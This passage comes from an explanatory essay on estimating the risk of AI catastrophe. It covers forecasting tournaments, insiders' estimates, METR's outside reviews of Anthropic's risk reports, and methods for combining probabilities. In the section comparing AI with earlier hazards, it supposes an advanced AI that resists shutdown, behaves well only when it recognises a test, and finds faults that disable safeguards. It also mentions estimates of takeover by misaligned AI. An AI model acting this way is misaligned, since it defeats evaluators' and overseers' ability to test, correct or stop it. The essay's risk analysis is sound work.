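| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
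| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If we treat them as a single result and compare the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

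The experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

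The institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, so the results give little reason to trust either side about extinction.

More questions will close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%, so the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. The question tests forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and people who agree about that still disagree about the danger.

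### Why many AI insiders give high estimates

The nuclear industry thought WASH-1400 too pessimistic, and DuPont disputed the ozone theory for more than a decade. By contrast, some of the people building AI warn that it could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

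Insiders disagree widely about the hazard of AI, even when they share expertise in the same technique. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while Field notes that LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

Well-informed people can still disagree widely about AI risk after learning each other's arguments. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading and debate, on which the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an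 existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Both the worried participants and the sceptics thought AI would probably exceed people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the worried participants and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon severe harm would come and how much time people would have to respond.

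Self-selection probably accounts for some of the gap. People who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety research, and then to be asked for their opinion as experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 study, suggested the worried participants, as did other effective altruists. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

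Samotsvety Forecasting shows that skilled generalists can also give high estimates. Most of its forecasters have strong records in public competitions, and some are superforecasters. They estimate a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with people's) will take over by 2100, though a takeover need not kill everyone. The group says that recruiting through social connections made it lean more towards effective altruism. Either those connections influenced its members' judgement, or people who had studied the arguments became more worried and more likely to join such circles.

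In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found signs of bias among the participants most worried about AI. Their long-range forecasts were unusually extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. That could affect sceptics too, since their long-range forecasts can't be checked soon either.

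The effect of commercial interest is harder to judge for AI than it was for CFCs. A company that calls its product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, and safety rules may burden smaller rivals more. But warnings can frighten customers and invite unwanted regulation. Safety researchers' grants and campaigners' donations both depend on people taking the danger seriously. Since these interests could bias estimates in either direction, they are a poor reason to adjust the insiders' figures.

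### Comparing AI with the earlier cases

The earlier cases differ from each other in what evidence people had to work with. AI lacks some of the most useful kinds.

| Feature | Earlier cases | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted theory | Nuclear physics gave limits on atmospheric ignition | No accepted theory predicts what aims a trained system will pursue |
| Natural analogue | Cosmic rays had already produced collisions like a collider's | The rise of humans over other animals, a loose and disputed comparison |
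| Precursors | Fires at reactors and eroded Shuttle seals | Failed safeguards and bad behaviour in tests |
| Repeated trials | 135 Shuttle flights and about 20,000 reactor-years | Constant use of existing systems, but few generations of them |
| Commercial interest | Strong for CFCs, absent for colliders | Very strong |
| Secrecy | The ignition report was classified for decades | Companies withhold much of the evidence |
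| A hazard that responds to safeguards | Hardly present | Possible, and central to the fear |

Nobody can calculate a worst case for AI, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for the atmosphere, because there is no accepted theory to base the calculation on. Researchers can predict fairly well how much an AI system's test scores will improve with more computing power, but those scores don't show whether an advanced system would try to prevent its own shutdown, which depends on its aims.

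Repeated trials of one AI system are also weaker evidence about its successors than they look. People use existing systems constantly, and each safe use is some evidence about that system. But a much more capable successor is more like a new rocket, and new rockets have tended to fail more often than their designers calculated. The accident people fear most might also come from the first system capable of causing it.

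AI has plenty of possible precursors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. Reactor analysts can estimate an accident rate from precursors because engineers broadly agree on the steps between a failed pump and a melted core. There is no agreed list of the steps between a missing filter and an epidemic, so analysts can count AI lapses but can't yet estimate a probability from them.

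The last row of the table shows the biggest difference between AI and the earlier cases. Reactors and ozone chemistry behaved the same way whether or not anyone was watching. Some of the tournament's participants argued that an advanced AI might have a reason to stop people from shutting it down. If so, it might also behave well whenever it recognised a test. Suppose a safe system always passes a test, and a dangerous one passes 90% of the time because it can usually tell when it is being tested. The safe system is then only 1.11 times as likely to pass as the dangerous one, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. If the dangerous system passed only 10% of the time, the safe one would be 10 times as likely to pass.

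Such a system would also undermine calculations that treat safeguards as independent. It could wait until all of them were weak, or find one fault that disabled them all. This resembles the common mode failures that worried Rasmussen's team, except that the common cause would be a system searching for weak points.

The comparison assumes that an AI would have such aims, which is one of the points the two sides dispute. The older methods apply much better to dangers that require no such aims, like an AI-caused error in a power grid.

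### Who is an expert on the hazard?

At Asilomar, the best-informed people were bacteriologists who had fed E. coli K-12 to volunteers. No single group is as well placed to judge AI catastrophe, because it would be a chain of events that belong to different fields. Machine learning researchers know most about how training shapes a system's behaviour. Specialists in disease, weapons and logistics are better placed to judge whether a hostile system could kill people in remote places, and people who study governments are better placed to judge how quickly governments would react. The sceptics and the worried participants of 2023 disagreed about all of these questions.

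A superforecaster might be better than a machine learning researcher at predicting how governments will react, but neither has any special knowledge of whether an engineered disease could reach everyone. When "AI experts" are asked for one overall probability, readers can't tell which parts of the answer rest on their expertise.

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities do the work most like the bacteriologists'. In 2023, one of the things both sides agreed on most strongly was that they would change their estimates if such testers found a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, or failed to find one by 2030. But answering one of the most informative questions that participants found would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between them.

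### An outside check on Anthropic

METR, a Californian nonprofit and one of the testing groups in that question, has since checked an AI company's risk estimates. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that dealt partly with the danger of AI speeding up AI research, which could produce more powerful systems before people know how to control them. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

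*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold.

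METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A separate assessment judged that by October Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although rates of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

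Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Early that month, Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently" cross the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had done so, basing this on what it expected from future models.

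The insiders had understated the acceleration, but outsiders without access had understated it more. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's staff had not expected a substantial one. Outsiders came closest once they could see Anthropic's data. They had also found a gap in the company's reasoning earlier in the year, when METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's February report overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before AI could do the research entirely by itself.

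Other outsiders can't fully check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and it is similar to the reason governments gave for classifying bomb research. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

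Evaluators had less independence in an earlier review of another part of the same risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Lewis's group had more freedom when it reviewed WASH-1400, because the study and its methods were already public.

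These reviews test whether a company describes its present systems accurately. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction by 2100, which depends on systems that nobody has built.

### The dispute over reference classes

Forecasters turn to comparisons when inspection can't settle the matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Ord's estimate of the risk of human extinction this century as one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. Ord's definition is broader than extinction, though, and includes anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the total risk of extinction at 5%, with about 3 points from AI.

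In *The Precipice*, Ord compares advanced AI with our own species. Humans control the fate of other animals because of their mental abilities, and would risk losing that control to something more capable. The worried group in the 2023 study made a similar comparison, pointing out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

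The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can use records of similar accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from theory. Forecasters of AI extinction have no suitable past cases or theory to work from, so in their view the published probabilities are guesses that look more precise than they are. They also pointed out that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill with very rare events.

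Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism applies as much to an estimate of 0.38% as to one of 3% or 10%. It does not show that the risk is low, and a government that ignores the danger is also acting on a guess. They can reply that governments can make policy on other grounds, for example by choosing measures that would be worthwhile whether the risk is high or low.

The "outside view" originally meant predicting a case from the record of similar ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, complained in 2021 that people had stretched the phrase to cover loose analogies, trends, deference to experts and even a general suspicion of strange ideas. Tetlock's evidence supports the original method, but people use that method's prestige to justify the others. Kokotajlo suggested dropping the phrase and naming the method actually used.

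The fact that new technologies have never wiped out humanity can be treated as a base rate. Suppose historians listed 50 major technologies, none of which had caused extinction. By the rule of three, that would exclude only risks above about 6% per technology. Excluding the experts' 3% would take about 100 such technologies, and excluding the superforecasters' 0.38% would take nearly 800. The record therefore counts against the highest estimates of AI risk but doesn't show which of these two groups is closer to the truth.

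The comparison with other species has the opposite weakness. It includes many extinctions, but they all followed the spread of one species, humans, which the extinct species had not designed, trained or tested. The less control people think training gives them over an AI's aims, the more alarming they will find this comparison. The choice of reference class therefore depends on how much control training gives, which is the technical question it was meant to avoid.

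### Borrowed tools

Several groups have proposed using probabilistic risk assessment for AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe by 2070, which Hadshar sets out, has the same structure as the calculation for a power cut at Surry. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build advanced AI systems that plan and act on their own, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that building safe ones would be much harder than building dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% that some would then seek power in ways that did great damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so

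0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14%.

Carlsmith's estimate for extinction or a similar catastrophe was lower, at about 5%.

At Surry, the first number came from a record of power cuts. Carlsmith's numbers are all judgements, and small changes in them greatly change the result. Raising each by 10 percentage points would give 25%, and lowering each by 10 points would give 6%. The breakdown is still useful, because a critic can reject the 40% while accepting the rest.

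The estimate also depends on how the analyst frames the chain. If a catastrophe requires many steps, multiplying their probabilities makes it look unlikely. The worried participants in the 2023 study argued instead that survival requires many things to go right. If it required five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be only 33%. AI analysts have to defend their chains by argument because they can't test them against plants and equipment, as reactor engineers can.

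A second tool is the "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AGI ends with people losing control of it. It is named after Arthur Compton's supposed limit on the risk of atmospheric ignition. In 2025 Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed that AI companies calculate it. Tegmark put it at about 90%. One clear merit of the proposal is that companies would have to publish their reasoning and governments could decide in advance what risk to accept.

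A Compton constant for AI would have a weaker basis than the physicists' calculations in 1945. They could calculate limits on reaction rates, while the AI figure would depend on guesses about systems that do not exist. If companies produced figures ranging from 0.1% to 90%, regulators would still have to judge the reasoning behind them.

People also cite Asilomar as a precedent for AI. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, held a conference there that produced a list of principles for AI. In March 2023 the institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Thousands of people signed its letter, but the companies continued training them.

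The biologists of 1974 were in a much better position to stop than AI companies are. They worked mostly in universities and depended largely on NIH grants. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and a company that paused alone might lose both. Asilomar is also an awkward precedent for anyone sure that AI is dangerous, because the feared epidemics never came. It supports the narrower proposal of limiting the riskiest work while specialists run experiments to test whether the danger is real, as Rowe and Martin did with polyoma.

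### Combining the two forecasts

A regulator who can't decide between the superforecasters and the experts could average them. The plain average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7%, but it depends almost entirely on the larger number. Cutting the superforecasters' figure to one in a million would lower the average only to 1.5%. Many forecasters therefore average the log-odds, which treat a tenfold difference between small probabilities as equally important at any level. For a probability p, the log-odds are

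L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For 0.38%, L is −5.57, and for 3% it is −3.48. Their average is −4.52, which converts back to a probability of about 1.1%. If the regulator trusts one group more, it can give that group more weight in the average. The table also shows the result for the final medians from the 2023 study, 0.12% and 20%, which cover existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

| Weights | 2022 tournament | 2023 study |
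|---|---|---|
| Three to one for the less worried group | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Three to one for the more worried group | 1.8% | 6.2% |

There is little evidence for any particular weighting of experts and superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate overall in the tournament, which suggests weighting them equally. The experts forecast AI progress better, which suggests favouring them, but superforecasters have since caught up on that subject. Cooke's method would set the weights using questions with known answers, but nobody has such questions about AI catastrophes.

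In the tournament, changing the weights from one extreme to the other triples the result. The choice of experts can matter as much. With three-to-one weights in favor of the more worried group, the result is 1.8% in the tournament and 6.2% in the 2023 study. A regulator who uses this method should therefore explain both how it chose the experts and how it weighted them.
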